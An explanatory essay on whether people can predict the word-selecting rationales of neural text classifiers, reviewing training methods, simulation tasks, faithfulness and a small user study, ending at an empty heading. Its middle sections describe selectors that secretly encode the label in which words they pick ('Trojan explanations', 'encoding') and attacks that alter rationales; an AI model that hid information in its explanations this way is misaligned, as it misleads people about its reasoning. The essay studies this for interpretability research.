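# Can people predict a model's rationale from examples?

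## Rationales, examples and tests of prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled texts by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a given text got its label. Some classifiers are therefore built to output both the label and the few words of the text on which it is based. Researchers call those words a rationale. A person who looks through a handful of texts with their labels and rationales might hope to learn how the classifier works, and so predict what it will do with the next text. Experiments can test whether people manage this, but they differ in what people have to predict, and a person can score well in one of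 them without any insight into the classifier.

### How a rationale model works

The sentence "The film is really not so much bad as bland" comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 one-sentence film reviews, each with one of five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. An ordinary classifier processes all ten words and outputs a probability for each label, and it might put most of the probability on "negative".

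A rationale model does the same job with two networks in sequence. The selector processes the whole sentence and gives each word a probability of being kept. Suppose it keeps "bad" and "bland" and drops the other eight words. The predictor then receives only those two words, with zeros in place of the rest, and predicts the label "negative". The user gets the label and the two words.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, where they call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". They wanted rationales to be short and sufficient, meaning that the predictor should reach nearly the same output from the rationale as from the full text. A rationale can meet both demands and still not be what a reader would want. "Bad" on its own is even shorter and would probably also lead to "negative", although the reviewer wrote that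 the film is *not so much* bad. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* A model correctly predicts a positive label and keeps the word "life-affirming" in its rationale, but the word does not reflect the author's view, and the rationale omits the "not" before it.

### How the selector learns to select

The training data contain sentences and labels, and no one marks the right words in them. The selector has to find useful words from the predictor's success or failure alone. Write z_i = 1 if the selector keeps word i and z_i = 0 if it drops it. Lei and colleagues train both networks together to minimise

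cost(z) = prediction error + λ₁ · Σ z_i + λ₂ · Σ |z_i − z_{i+1}|

The λ₁ term penalises every word kept. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. In the running example, with both λs at 1, keeping "bad" and "bland" gives a penalty of 5 (two words and three switches), while keeping "bad as bland" gives a penalty of 4 (three words and one switch). Without the penalty, the selector can pass on the whole sentence, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, and the result is an ordinary classifier.

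A selector that either keeps or drops each word is hard to train by gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. The training program works out how the loss would change if each internal number moved a little, then moves the number in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change inside the selector either leaves the choice of words as it was or flips it, so there is no slope to follow. Averaging the loss over every possible selection, weighted by its probability, would restore a slope, but ten words allow 1,024 selections, and a beer review of 145 words, the average length in the data that Lei and colleagues used, allows about 4 × 10⁴³.

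Lei and colleagues get around this by sampling, with a method called policy gradient (also REINFORCE). The gradient of the average cost with respect to the selector's parameters θ equals the average of

cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where p(z | x) is the probability that the selector gives to selection z for text x. The training program can estimate this from a few draws. It samples some selections, runs the predictor on each, computes the costs, and makes each sampled selection less probable in proportion to its cost, so that the cheap selections gain on the expensive ones. The method needs no slope through the choice itself, only through its probability.

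Bastings and colleagues instead use a continuous relaxation of the choice to keep or drop each word. For each word they draw a number from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretch the range slightly at both ends (to between −0.1 and 1.1, say), and then set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The predictor receives each word's numerical representation multiplied by its number, so a word can be fully in, fully out or partly in. Since the number varies smoothly with the selector's parameters almost everywhere, ordinary gradient descent works. The expected share of kept words also has an exact formula, which they use to steer training towards a chosen share.

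With about 40% of the text kept, their model labelled 45.84% of the film-review test sentences correctly, against 42.22% for a sampling-trained model and 47.4% for a classifier given the full text. The figures are low because there are five labels, many of them hard to tell apart. The design is still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) make a hard choice when computing the label and treat it as a soft one when computing gradients, with a penalty that pulls the rationale towards a target length, about 10% of a film review. They also describe a "chicken and egg" problem that the architecture has always had, in which the selector learns from a predictor that has learnt only from what the selector passed on.

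### What a person can be asked to predict

Someone who has studied some input-output examples (inputs shown with the model's label, its rationale or both) can face at least three different tasks.

In *rationale matching*, the person chooses which of several candidate rationales the model produced. An item might read: "For 'The film is really not so much bad as bland', did the model select (a) 'bad' and 'bland' or (b) 'not' and 'bland'?" Offering candidates keeps the task manageable, since the person would otherwise have to pick one of 1,024 possible selections of words from this sentence. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind in which participants scored close to chance. Rationale matching resembles the "binary forced choice" that *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017)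 lists among possible experiments, but in that experiment people pick the explanation they find better, so no answer is wrong.

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output on a new input, such as the label it will give to "A loving little film of considerable appeal". The name comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who specify that the person must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output", so if the model would mislabel the sentence, the correct answer is that wrong label. In their version, the person is given an explanation of that same input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separate the explained examples from the test inputs, because an explanation can reveal the output.

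In *counterfactual simulation*, a person learns what the model did with one input and predicts what it will do with an altered version. For example, the person might be told that the model labelled "not so much bad as bland" negative, then asked how it will label "not so much bad as subtle". Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed a harder task, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give some desired output. Hase and Bansal turned it into a prediction task, partly because asking people for creative edits does not scale, and later studies mostly follow them. When a language model writes out its reasons, the altered input can be a related question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, so the person should expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well.

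A person who succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another. They may predict that the model will call a sentence negative without knowing whether its rationale will include "bad", "bland" or both. They may also pick the right two-word rationale but misjudge how the predictor will classify those words without the rest of the sentence.

### Chance levels and trivial baselines

The *chance level* of a test is the average score from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely options and 20% with five. Individual scores vary around this average. On 20 two-option questions, a person who flips a coin each time gets between 6 and 14 right about 96 times in 100, so 13 correct answers from a single participant are only weak evidence that they can do better than guessing.

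However, a participant can beat chance without understanding the model. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right 70% of the time. A participant who works out the correct label for each review and assumes that the model gets it too will predict 70% of the model's outputs, far above the 50% expected by chance. They will mispredict every one of the model's errors, which are the cases where knowledge of this particular model would have shown. The score of a fixed rule such as "it is always right" is a *trivial baseline*, and a result above chance but at the baseline is no evidence of understanding.

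Someone can predict a real model's outputs better than chance without knowing its rationale. One of the rationale models that Zheng and colleagues trained on the film-review sentences labelled 41.5% of the test set "negative", so someone who always guessed "negative" would match it that often. Someone who always gave the true label would match it 47.3% of the time, which is the model's accuracy, while random guessing among the five labels would match it 20% of the time. Rationale matching can also be possible without learning anything from the examples. If the false option consists of "the" and "as", anyone can reject it without seeing an example, so the false rationale has to look about as sensible as the true one.

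Experimenters have two main defences. Hase and Bansal balance the test items by whether the model was right. With two labels and half the items drawn from the model's errors, "it is always right" falls to 50%, though the test then contains far more errors than a user of a 70% classifier would meet. The other defence is to measure people, or whatever stands in for them, with and without the explanation, and to count only the difference. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who use language models as the predictors, then divide that difference by the room that was left:

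(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Rises from 70% to 76% and from 90% to 96% are both six points, but the first closes a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction and the second closes three fifths. When the starting gap is small, minor chance variations in the data change this fraction a lot.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and predictability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Predictability*, which the technical literature usually calls simulatability, is whether people can anticipate what the model does. Any of the three can occur without the others.

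A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce what people find convincing, but nothing ties its output to the computation of the classifier it is meant to explain. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend and mistakes such an explanation for the model's reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that, across their experiment, an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with how well it let people infer the model's other answers. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and gave a coherent reason about pork in a Muslim country, but then said it was not hard to get pork belly there.

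It is easy to construct a faithful explanation that doesn't help people predict a model. Chen and colleagues note that the full list of a network's internal numbers is a perfectly faithful account of it. Hardly anyone could predict a single label from that list, and it isn't plausible either. A model can also be predictable for reasons that nobody would find plausible. If a classifier called every review of more than twenty words negative, people might notice after a few examples and predict its labels flawlessly, while thinking length a silly reason to call a review negative.

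Only the remaining gap, between predictability and faithfulness, is contested. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, although they have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. In a two-label task, users could even work out every label, because highlighted punctuation means that the classifier's answer is the opposite of the correct one. Mayne and colleagues nonetheless base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Random highlights would help little on their test, because the explanation is for one input and the prediction is for another. But an explanation could still do well by citing a feature that merely correlates with the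 one the model uses, as long as the correlation holds. Such a test directly measures how informative an explanation is about the model's behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, therefore distinguish simulatability from faithfulness and use simulatability as a common yardstick for different kinds of explanation.

There is also no direct measure of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on substitutes that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Dai and Goebel, like many before them, hold that the architecture of rationale models guarantees faithfulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg treat any such claim as something to verify. The architecture does prevent the predictor from receiving the words that the selector drops, but it doesn't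 show how the selector, which had access to the whole sentence, chose the words it kept.

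## The argument that word selection must itself be understood

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale explains little unless someone also understands why the selector chose those words. They point out that anyone could build a model with the standard architecture that loses no accuracy but produces worthless rationales.

### A selector that passes on the answer

In a task with two labels, positive and negative, the selector could consist of an ordinary black-box classifier, c′, and a simple program, s′. The classifier processes the whole sentence and outputs a label. The program then passes on the first word if the label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor, c, receives these one or two words and learns to reproduce the label from c′.

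For "The film is really not so much bad as bland", c′ might output "negative". Then s′ passes on "The film", and c outputs "negative" because it has learnt that two words mean negative and one word means positive. For "A loving little film of considerable appeal", c′ outputs "positive", s′ passes on "A", and c outputs "positive". The labels are as accurate as those of c′, which had the full text, and the rationales are very short. But "The film" is no reason to call a review negative. The real reasons are inside c′, and the user learns nothing about them from the rationale.

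Any user would notice something odd about these rationales, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. In this version, s′ passes on the three most positive words in the sentence if c′ outputs "positive", and the three most negative if it outputs "negative". It ranks words by how close their numerical representations are to those of words on a fixed list. One review in the film data calls a film "neither as funny nor as clever" as *Tremors*, "though an agreeably unpretentious way to spend ninety minutes". Suppose c′ outputs "positive" because reviews that mention a running time happened to be positive in its training data. The rationale might then be "funny", "clever" and "agreeably". This looks sensible, but c′ relied on none of these words, and the reviewer used "funny" and "clever" to say what the film lacks.

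A single network can learn to imitate c′ and s′ together, and the resulting selector shows no visible trace of the construction. A flexible selector that learns only from the predictor's success could also arrive at the same arrangement without anyone intending it.

This problem can occur even with training methods that require *comprehensive* rationales, meaning that the words left out should no longer be enough to predict the label. The requirement only constrains what the selector leaves out, so the selector can pass on every relevant word and add the first one or two words of the sentence as a cue, and the predictor can then use only the cue. Zheng and colleagues add that the longer rationale makes the problem harder to spot, because it looks more reasonable.

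Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove something similar about two established tests, ROAR and FRESH, which check how well the unselected part of an input predicts the label. In their example, the input is three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is heads, the label matches *a* nine times in ten, and if *c* is tails, it matches *b* nine times in ten. A selector that shows only *a* when *c* is heads and only *b* when *c* is tails leaves nothing behind that predicts the label. It therefore gets a perfect score on both tests, even though the user never sees *c*, which determines whether *a* or *b* matters.

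Everyone already accepts that the predictor is a black box, and Zheng and colleagues do not ask for an explanation of it. They ask what is interpretable about the model if the selector is a black box too. They compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. Similar images get similar numbers, yet nobody offers the numbers as an explanation, because nobody understands how the network arrived at them. I think the comparison is a little unfair, since a reader can check a rationale's words against the sentence and disagree with the choice. But it does show that a process nobody understands can produce recognisable output.

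### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already described two such failures. In a *Trojan explanation*, the rationale carries information in a form its reader would not expect. The code of one or two words is an example. A selector could also pick words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for the other, or select commas for one and full stops for the other.

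A *dominant selector* can convey its own label to the predictor without a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learnt to imitate rationales written by people. In its training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed", but people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So the selector reaches the label "negative" because of "Iran" but gives the predictor "disappointed", which also leads it to "negative". If the film were about Hawaii, the label would be positive. A person who had seen the rationale would expect it to stay negative, since "disappointed" is still there. The disguised selector with its three strongest words fails in much the same way.

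A developer might use rationales to find out whether a wrong label came from selecting the wrong words or from misinterpreting the right ones. In this example, the mistake would lead the developer to conclude that the predictor gives "disappointed" too much weight and to repair the wrong part of the model.

To see whether codes might exist in real rationale models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's label from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without the words. For the design by Lei and colleagues, this network was right 59.7% of the time on single film-review sentences and 69.1% on longer reviews, where chance is 50%. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 41.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. For a model whose selector and predictor are trained one after the other instead of jointly, the two film scores were only 52.2%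 and 54.2%.

As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern. A selector that isn't encoding the label would also produce such patterns. For instance, if reviewers need more words to complain than to praise, the negative rationales will be longer. And if the model predicts one label more often, always guessing that label will be right more than 50% of the time.

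### Whether the words should come before the label

The two papers agree on what goes wrong but propose opposite remedies. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selector which learns from the labels can always make a hidden decision first, so a model described as selecting and then predicting may instead predict, select and predict again. They propose making this order explicit, in a scheme they call *predict-select-verify*. The predictor labels the full text, the selector picks words that support this label, and the predictor then checks that those words alone lead to the same label. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the label comes from the full text, whereas selecting first often does. On the longer film reviews, the design by Lei and colleagues made about 22% more errors than a comparable classifier that used the full text.

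Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come before the prediction. They argue that the selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers whatever bears on any of the labels and leaves the predictor to weigh it. They also object that the other scheme gives the predictor sentences with most of the words masked. These are unlike normal text, so the predictor's output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly dealt with this by using a language model first trained to fill in masked words, and by giving it randomly masked texts again when they trained it for the task.

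Predict-select-verify is close to the c′, s′, c construction, except that the user knows about it. The user is no longer misled about the order, but still doesn't learn why the classifier chose the label. "Disappointed" would pass the verification step whenever the predictor calls that word negative by itself, whatever role "Iran" played. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the selected words need not include all the evidence that the predictor used. Choosing words to fit a label is also risky because, as Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled*, explanation methods that work from a chosen label can make that label look more likely than it is.

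Changing the order is therefore not enough for someone who wants to predict the model's next output. A selector that collected evidence without bias would help, but Zheng and colleagues concede that confirming a selector does this would again require understanding it.

### Possible codes and learned codes

An obvious objection to Zheng and colleagues is that they wrote their selector by hand, and a code that is possible may never arise in training. Later work weakens this objection but doesn't settle the question for text.

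In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) study selectors and predictors that are trained together with a penalty for each selected feature (a word, a pixel or a number in a table). They prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature. With ten words and five labels, for example, the selector can keep the first word for "strongly negative", the second for "negative" and so on, and the predictor can get the label from the position alone. The penalty meant to keep rationales short thus favours this code over selecting several words that support the label.

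They also found a code in practice. L2X, which trains its selector and predictor jointly, classified handwritten digits from a single pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the information must lie in which pixel the selector chose. But a selector limited to one pixel can hardly succeed without a code. One that may keep a quarter of a sentence has other ways to succeed, and training may not reach the theoretical optimum.

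Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, tested a less extreme case. Each input consists of eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas produces the label, so a correct explanation always includes it. But a selector can drop the eleventh number whenever it is, for example, positive, because the predictor can infer the formula from the zero left in its place. In theory, this hides the number half the time without reducing accuracy. INVASE, another jointly trained method, identified it in about 51% of cases, close to that prediction. L2X identified it in about 58%, but also missed many of the other relevant numbers, so INVASE is the clearer evidence. If INVASE had always selected the eleventh number, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant numbers, up from between 83% and 90%.

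Two methods designed to prevent such codes identified the number essentially every time. One, REAL-x, first trains the predictor on randomly chosen features, so that the predictor cannot adapt to the selector's choices. The other, by Ellinson and colleagues, replaces the dropped features with random values from the data, which are harder to recognise than zeros. Both methods stop the predictor from exploiting the choice of features, but they don't show why the selector made that choice.

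Besides joint training, keeping an explanation small can also cause trouble. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, a 2025 paper on networks that classify graphs, proves that an explanation reduced to the smallest part that distinguishes the labels can score zero on faithfulness, because it may leave out other causes of the prediction.

For text, the most useful contribution is the definition of *encoding* by Puli and colleagues. It compares two probabilities:

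P(label | the text contains these words) and P(label | the selector chose these words)

The choice of words itself carries information about the label if the label's probability given the words in their positions changes once we also know that the selector chose them. For example, some reviews might read "My day was terrible, but the movie was good", while others end with "not great". A selector could judge the film by the words at the end but pass on "terrible" only when the film is bad. If, say, 60% of the reviews with "terrible" in that position are negative, the word alone justifies 60% confidence that a review is negative, while knowing that the selector chose it justifies 100%. Puli and colleagues built a measure of this difference and found the effect, which they call encoding, in explanations that language models generated for the sentiment of film reviews. Encoding therefore occurs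 with real text, but this result doesn't show how common it is in the rationale models of the previous section.

A selector that encodes can still be useful. Someone who searches long records for relevant passages and will judge them personally only needs the selector to find them reliably. Zheng and colleagues' argument matters for people who want to know why the model gave a label or what it will do next.

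### What understanding would have to cover

No standard method exists for interpreting the inside of a selector, so Zheng and colleagues use a necessary condition, that a person who understands the selector should be able to anticipate its choices. This condition is not sufficient, because anyone who can guess the label can easily anticipate the choices of the paper's own disguised selector, which always picks the three strongest words for that label, even though c′ remains opaque.

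Anticipating choices on new inputs requires some general rule, and Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, propose a way to measure how good such a rule is. They work with scores instead of rationales. A method called SHAP gives each word a number between −1 and 1 for how far it pushed the model towards or away from a label. A rule states which words it applies to and the range in which their scores should fall. It has three measures of quality:

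- *Coverage* is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is the share of those words whose scores really fall in the stated range.
- *Sharpness* is, roughly, 1 minus the probability that the score of a randomly drawn word would fall in that range.

In one film review, "memorable" has a score of 0.48. A reader might conclude that all words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. This rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, since hardly any word scores that high, but it is valid for only 3.1% of the words it covers. To raise that validity to 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which reduced sharpness to 28.6%. The widened rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive label. Even the natural belief that words like "the" and "of" score within 0.05 of zero holds only 64%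 of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also wrote nine rules using 300 sentences and a purpose-built program, which took them about three hours. The rules cover every word and are valid for 89.4% of the words in 1,910 other sentences, but the score ranges they predict are so wide that a random score would fall inside them about 75% of the time. Rules derived from fewer sentences did worse. Zhou and colleagues used fixed recipes to imitate what a reader might conclude from 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences. With ten sentences, only one kind of general rule, about common function words, was valid more than 80% of the time. Recording a separate range for every word worked better, but thirty sentences then produced over 500 rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

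The same three measures could apply to rules about rationales if "kept" and "dropped" replaced scores, but they would need the same caution about baselines. For example, if a selector keeps a quarter of all words, the rule "it drops every word" is valid 75% of the time.

A short calculation, which is my own and not from any of these papers, shows why a handful of examples can leave a wrong rule standing. Suppose a rule predicts the wrong rationale for 10% of inputs. The probability that it fits ten randomly chosen examples is

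0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about a third of the time, a person who checks the rule carefully against all ten will find nothing wrong with it. Bringing the probability below 5% takes 29 examples (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A person who considers twenty different rules of this quality should expect about seven of them to survive ten examples. Ten examples are enough to expose a very bad rule, since one that is wrong half the time survives them only about once in a thousand. But a rule that is right for 90% of ordinary inputs may do much worse on a test made of unusual ones, if that is where its errors lie.

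## The experiment that matched rationales to sentences

Zheng and colleagues followed their argument with an experiment on two trained rationale models. They replaced one word of a film review with a near-synonym and recorded whether the model's rationale changed. Then they showed people some of the results and asked them to match each selection of words to its version of the sentence. Zheng and colleagues presented the work at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in July 2022.

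### Two models and one replaced word

Both models assign one of the five sentiment labels to each sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The *relaxation model* uses the continuous relaxation by Bastings and colleagues, and the *policy-gradient model* uses the sampling method by Lei and colleagues. Each is a small network with about 7.3 million parameters and took about 15 minutes to train on a laptop.

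Zheng and colleagues trained seven policy-gradient models with different penalties and kept the one that selected nearly the same share of words as the relaxation model. Without this step, one model could have had fewer changes simply because it selected fewer words. However, they trained only one relaxation model, so the results come from just two networks, and training either design again might have given different figures.

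To alter a sentence, a program hides a noun, verb or adjective. BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, proposes 30 words for the gap, which helps keep the sentence natural. To preserve the meaning, the program accepts only synonyms of the original word listed in WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each meaning. If several proposals qualify, the program uses the one BERT ranks highest, and if none do, it leaves the original word in place.

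Many of the results are unremarkable, such as "the use of CGI" becoming "the usage of CGI". But the program accepts a synonym for any meaning of a word, including meanings the word doesn't have in the sentence. For example, "The film is really not so much bad as bland" became "not so often bad as bland", which has a different meaning. Other replacements broke the grammar, as in "This road movie give you emotional whiplash". If a selector changes its choice after an error like that, we learn little about how it treats synonyms.

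Five graduate students with experience in machine learning checked 100 of the replacements, 20 each, and judged that the sentiment stayed the same in 91. Only one person judged each replacement, so it is unclear how often two judges would have agreed. Zheng and colleagues add that the original rationale remained adequate for all 91 sentences. But on the form in their appendix, the questions about the rationale apply only if the judge first decides that the label should change, so a judge who decided it shouldn't had no occasion to reject the old rationale. The check therefore barely tested the claim, though it is still plausible because a synonym rarely changes which parts of a review matter.

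The models' own labels changed little overall. The share of sentences with any given label shifted by at most 1.5 percentage points for the relaxation model and 5 points for the policy-gradient model. These shares can stay the same even when individual labels change, because a sentence that goes from negative to positive offsets one that goes the other way. When measuring the rationales, Zheng and colleagues used only replacements that left the model's label unchanged.

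### How often and where the rationales changed

Zheng and colleagues counted a change whenever a word entered or left the rationale.

| | Relaxation model | Policy-gradient model |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences with the correct label | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed the selection of exactly one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
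| Changes that fell on the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

Most changes were small. When the policy-gradient model's rationale changed, it gained or lost a single word in about 95% of cases. For the relaxation model, the figure was 76%.

Poor replacements cannot account for most of these changes. If 9% of the replacements altered the sentiment, as in the human check, and every one of those changed the rationale, they would explain about 40% of the cases in which the policy-gradient model's rationale changed, and 27% for the relaxation model. Grammatical errors could explain more of them, since the judges only had to consider the sentiment.

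The relaxation model's figure may also be somewhat inflated. This model gives each word a number between 0 and 1, and Zheng and colleagues treat every word above 0 as selected. A drop from 0.05 to 0 hardly alters what the predictor receives, but it counts as a change just like a drop from 1 to 0. The policy-gradient model gives each word either 0 or 1, so it doesn't have this problem.

The two models differ most in where the changes occur. The rule "if anything changes, it will be the replaced word" is useful for the policy-gradient model, where it holds for nearly four changes in five, but it fails 70% of the time for the relaxation model. The relaxation model's selection often changed five or more words away from the replacement, and the typical distance was about twice that of the policy-gradient model. In both models, this distance was roughly the same in short and long sentences, so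 the selectors seem to rely mostly on nearby words.

Zheng and colleagues looked for other patterns that might help someone predict the changes, but found few. The changes were spread fairly evenly from the beginning to the end of the sentences. Most sentences changed under some replacements and not others, so the changes didn't come from a small group of fragile sentences that a user could learn to distrust.

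Adjectives in the rationales changed less often than verbs. In the relaxation model, adjectives made up 24.8% of the rationale words but only 14.2% of the changes, while verbs made up 16.0% of the words and 21.9% of the changes. The policy-gradient model showed the same tendency. Zheng and colleagues suggest that adjectives and adverbs are stable because they carry most of the sentiment. But adverbs may be stable partly because the procedure isn't designed to replace them. Most of the policy-gradient model's changes fall on the replaced word, so its adverbs had few opportunities to change.

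These rationales could be unstable simply because many reviews contain more evidence than a selector needs, and the penalty on length forces it to leave some out. In "Benefits from a strong performance", both "Benefits" and "strong" sound positive. If the selector's score for "Benefits" is close to the cutoff for keeping it, a slight change elsewhere in the sentence can change whether it is kept. Zheng and colleagues point out that unstable selections could also serve as the hidden cues in their theoretical argument, but they did not test for this.

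*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) later confirmed this instability using attacks designed to change a model's rationale while keeping its label the same. Under attack, the models selected more meaningless words and dropped words that people had marked as relevant. Neither training on human-marked rationales nor training meant to make the labels more robust prevented this. Zheng and colleagues' figures are a better guide to ordinary use, because they did not choose their replacements to do the most damage, as an attacker would.

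But an unstable selector can still be predictable. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on at 19.9 and off at 20.1, and anyone who knows the setting can predict when it will switch. Zheng and colleagues needed participants to find out whether people can learn when a selector will switch.

### What the participants did

The participants were graduate students with knowledge of machine learning. They first saw ten true examples. Each example showed an original sentence and its altered version, with the words the model had selected from each sentence in bold. In one example, "Escapism in its purest form" became "Escapism in its purest kind". They then answered 20 questions with two options each, one correct and one "mismatched".

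One question was about a review that praises "a strong performance from Zhao" and adds that "it's Dong Jie's face you remember at the end". In the altered version, "solid" replaces "strong". The two options marked these words in the original sentence:

- (a) "Benefits", "strong", "performance", "face" and "remember"
- (b) "strong", "face" and "remember"

Each option also marked a selection of words in the altered sentence, and the participants decided which pair of selections came from the model. This test is an example of rationale matching because the participants did not have to make their own predictions, although Zheng and colleagues describe the result on their conference poster as a measure of forward simulation.

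The whole session took less than 15 minutes. At the end, the participants explained their decisions. Some cited grammar or unusual word choices, and there was also "lots of guessing". The participants got 45 of 80 answers right, which Zheng and colleagues describe as basically random guessing. They conclude that people do not understand the selector even when the change to the sentence is minimal.

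Zheng and colleagues report only this total, not individual scores or separate scores for the two models. They also don't give the number of participants, but 80 answers at 20 questions each implies four. They nevertheless conclude in their poster that the more accurate relaxation model is less understandable than the policy-gradient model, and suggest that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The stability figures give this some support, but they come from one network of each kind, and the user study doesn't show that people found one model harder to follow than the other.

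### How much 45 correct answers can show

These calculations are my own. A score of 45 out of 80 is 56%. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the score would be at least this far from 40, in either direction, about 31% of the time. So the result isn't good evidence that the participants did better than guessing.

The result is also not good evidence that they were only guessing. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from about 45% to 67%. It includes 50%, but also 60% and 65%, which would mean people had learnt something about the selector.

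At least 50 of the 80 answers must be correct for the result to differ from chance at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how often participants with some real ability would reach that number.

| True accuracy | Probability of at least 50 correct out of 80 |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 37% |
| 65% | about 72% |
| 70% | about 94% |

The study would probably have detected a true accuracy of 70%, but it would have missed one of 60% more often than not. Exactly 45 correct answers are about 1.5 times as likely at 60% accuracy as under guessing, and about 15 times less likely at 70%. So the participants very likely didn't have a good grasp of what the selector would do, but they may have had a slight one.

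These figures assume that all 80 answers are independent, which is doubtful because each person gave 20 of them. The total of 45 correct answers could come from three participants with 10 and one with 15, or from three with 11 and one with 12. Without individual scores, we can't tell these cases apart. In the first case, one participant might have worked something out, although if all four were guessing, at least one would still get 15 or more right about 8% of the time.

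Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering with a correction factor,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person. Even a small correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 80 answers then carry only as much information as 41 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 41% to 70%.

Answers to the same question may also be correlated. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether all four participants got the same 20 questions. If they did, one misleading option could have led all four to the same wrong answer, and the study sampled only 20 cases of the selector's behaviour.

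### What the wrong options leave to go on

Even a larger study of the same kind wouldn't settle what a low score means, because that depends on how the wrong options were made. Zheng and colleagues don't say how they made them, but they describe the task as matching rationale patterns to the sentences before and after the replacement. The wrong option therefore probably swaps the two patterns, so that the selection from the original sentence appears in the altered one and vice versa. In the question about Zhao, option (a) would then pair the longer selection with "strong" and the shorter one with "solid", and option (b) would reverse them.

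A swap is useful because both options look equally sensible, so participants can't find the right answer by choosing the rationale they would have selected themselves.

But a swap also prevents participants from using most of what they might have learnt. Suppose someone has noticed that the selector usually keeps adjectives and drops words like "the" and "of". This is correct and would help them predict rationales in general, but it can't rule out either option, because both contain the same two patterns. They would need to know whether "performance" enters the rationale next to "strong" or next to "solid". Knowing that changes usually fall on the replaced word wouldn't help either, because both options show the change in the same place.

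The ten examples are little help with such questions. A participant who sees what happened when "form" became "kind" learns almost nothing about "strong" and "solid", unless the selector follows a general rule, such as keeping the more common of two synonyms. Most people would need many more than ten examples to notice a rule like that.

Swapped options also restrict the test to sentences whose rationale changed, since otherwise the two options would be identical. Among replacements that preserved the label, the rationale stayed exactly the same 66.5% of the time for the relaxation model and 77.4% for the policy-gradient model. Someone who always predicted "no change" would be right that often on those replacements but would get no credit for it here. If the options were swaps, the 56% measures how well people predict the direction of a change they already know took place. This is a legitimate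 question about a selector, but a person could fail to answer it and still know a good deal about what the selector does.

### The missing positive control

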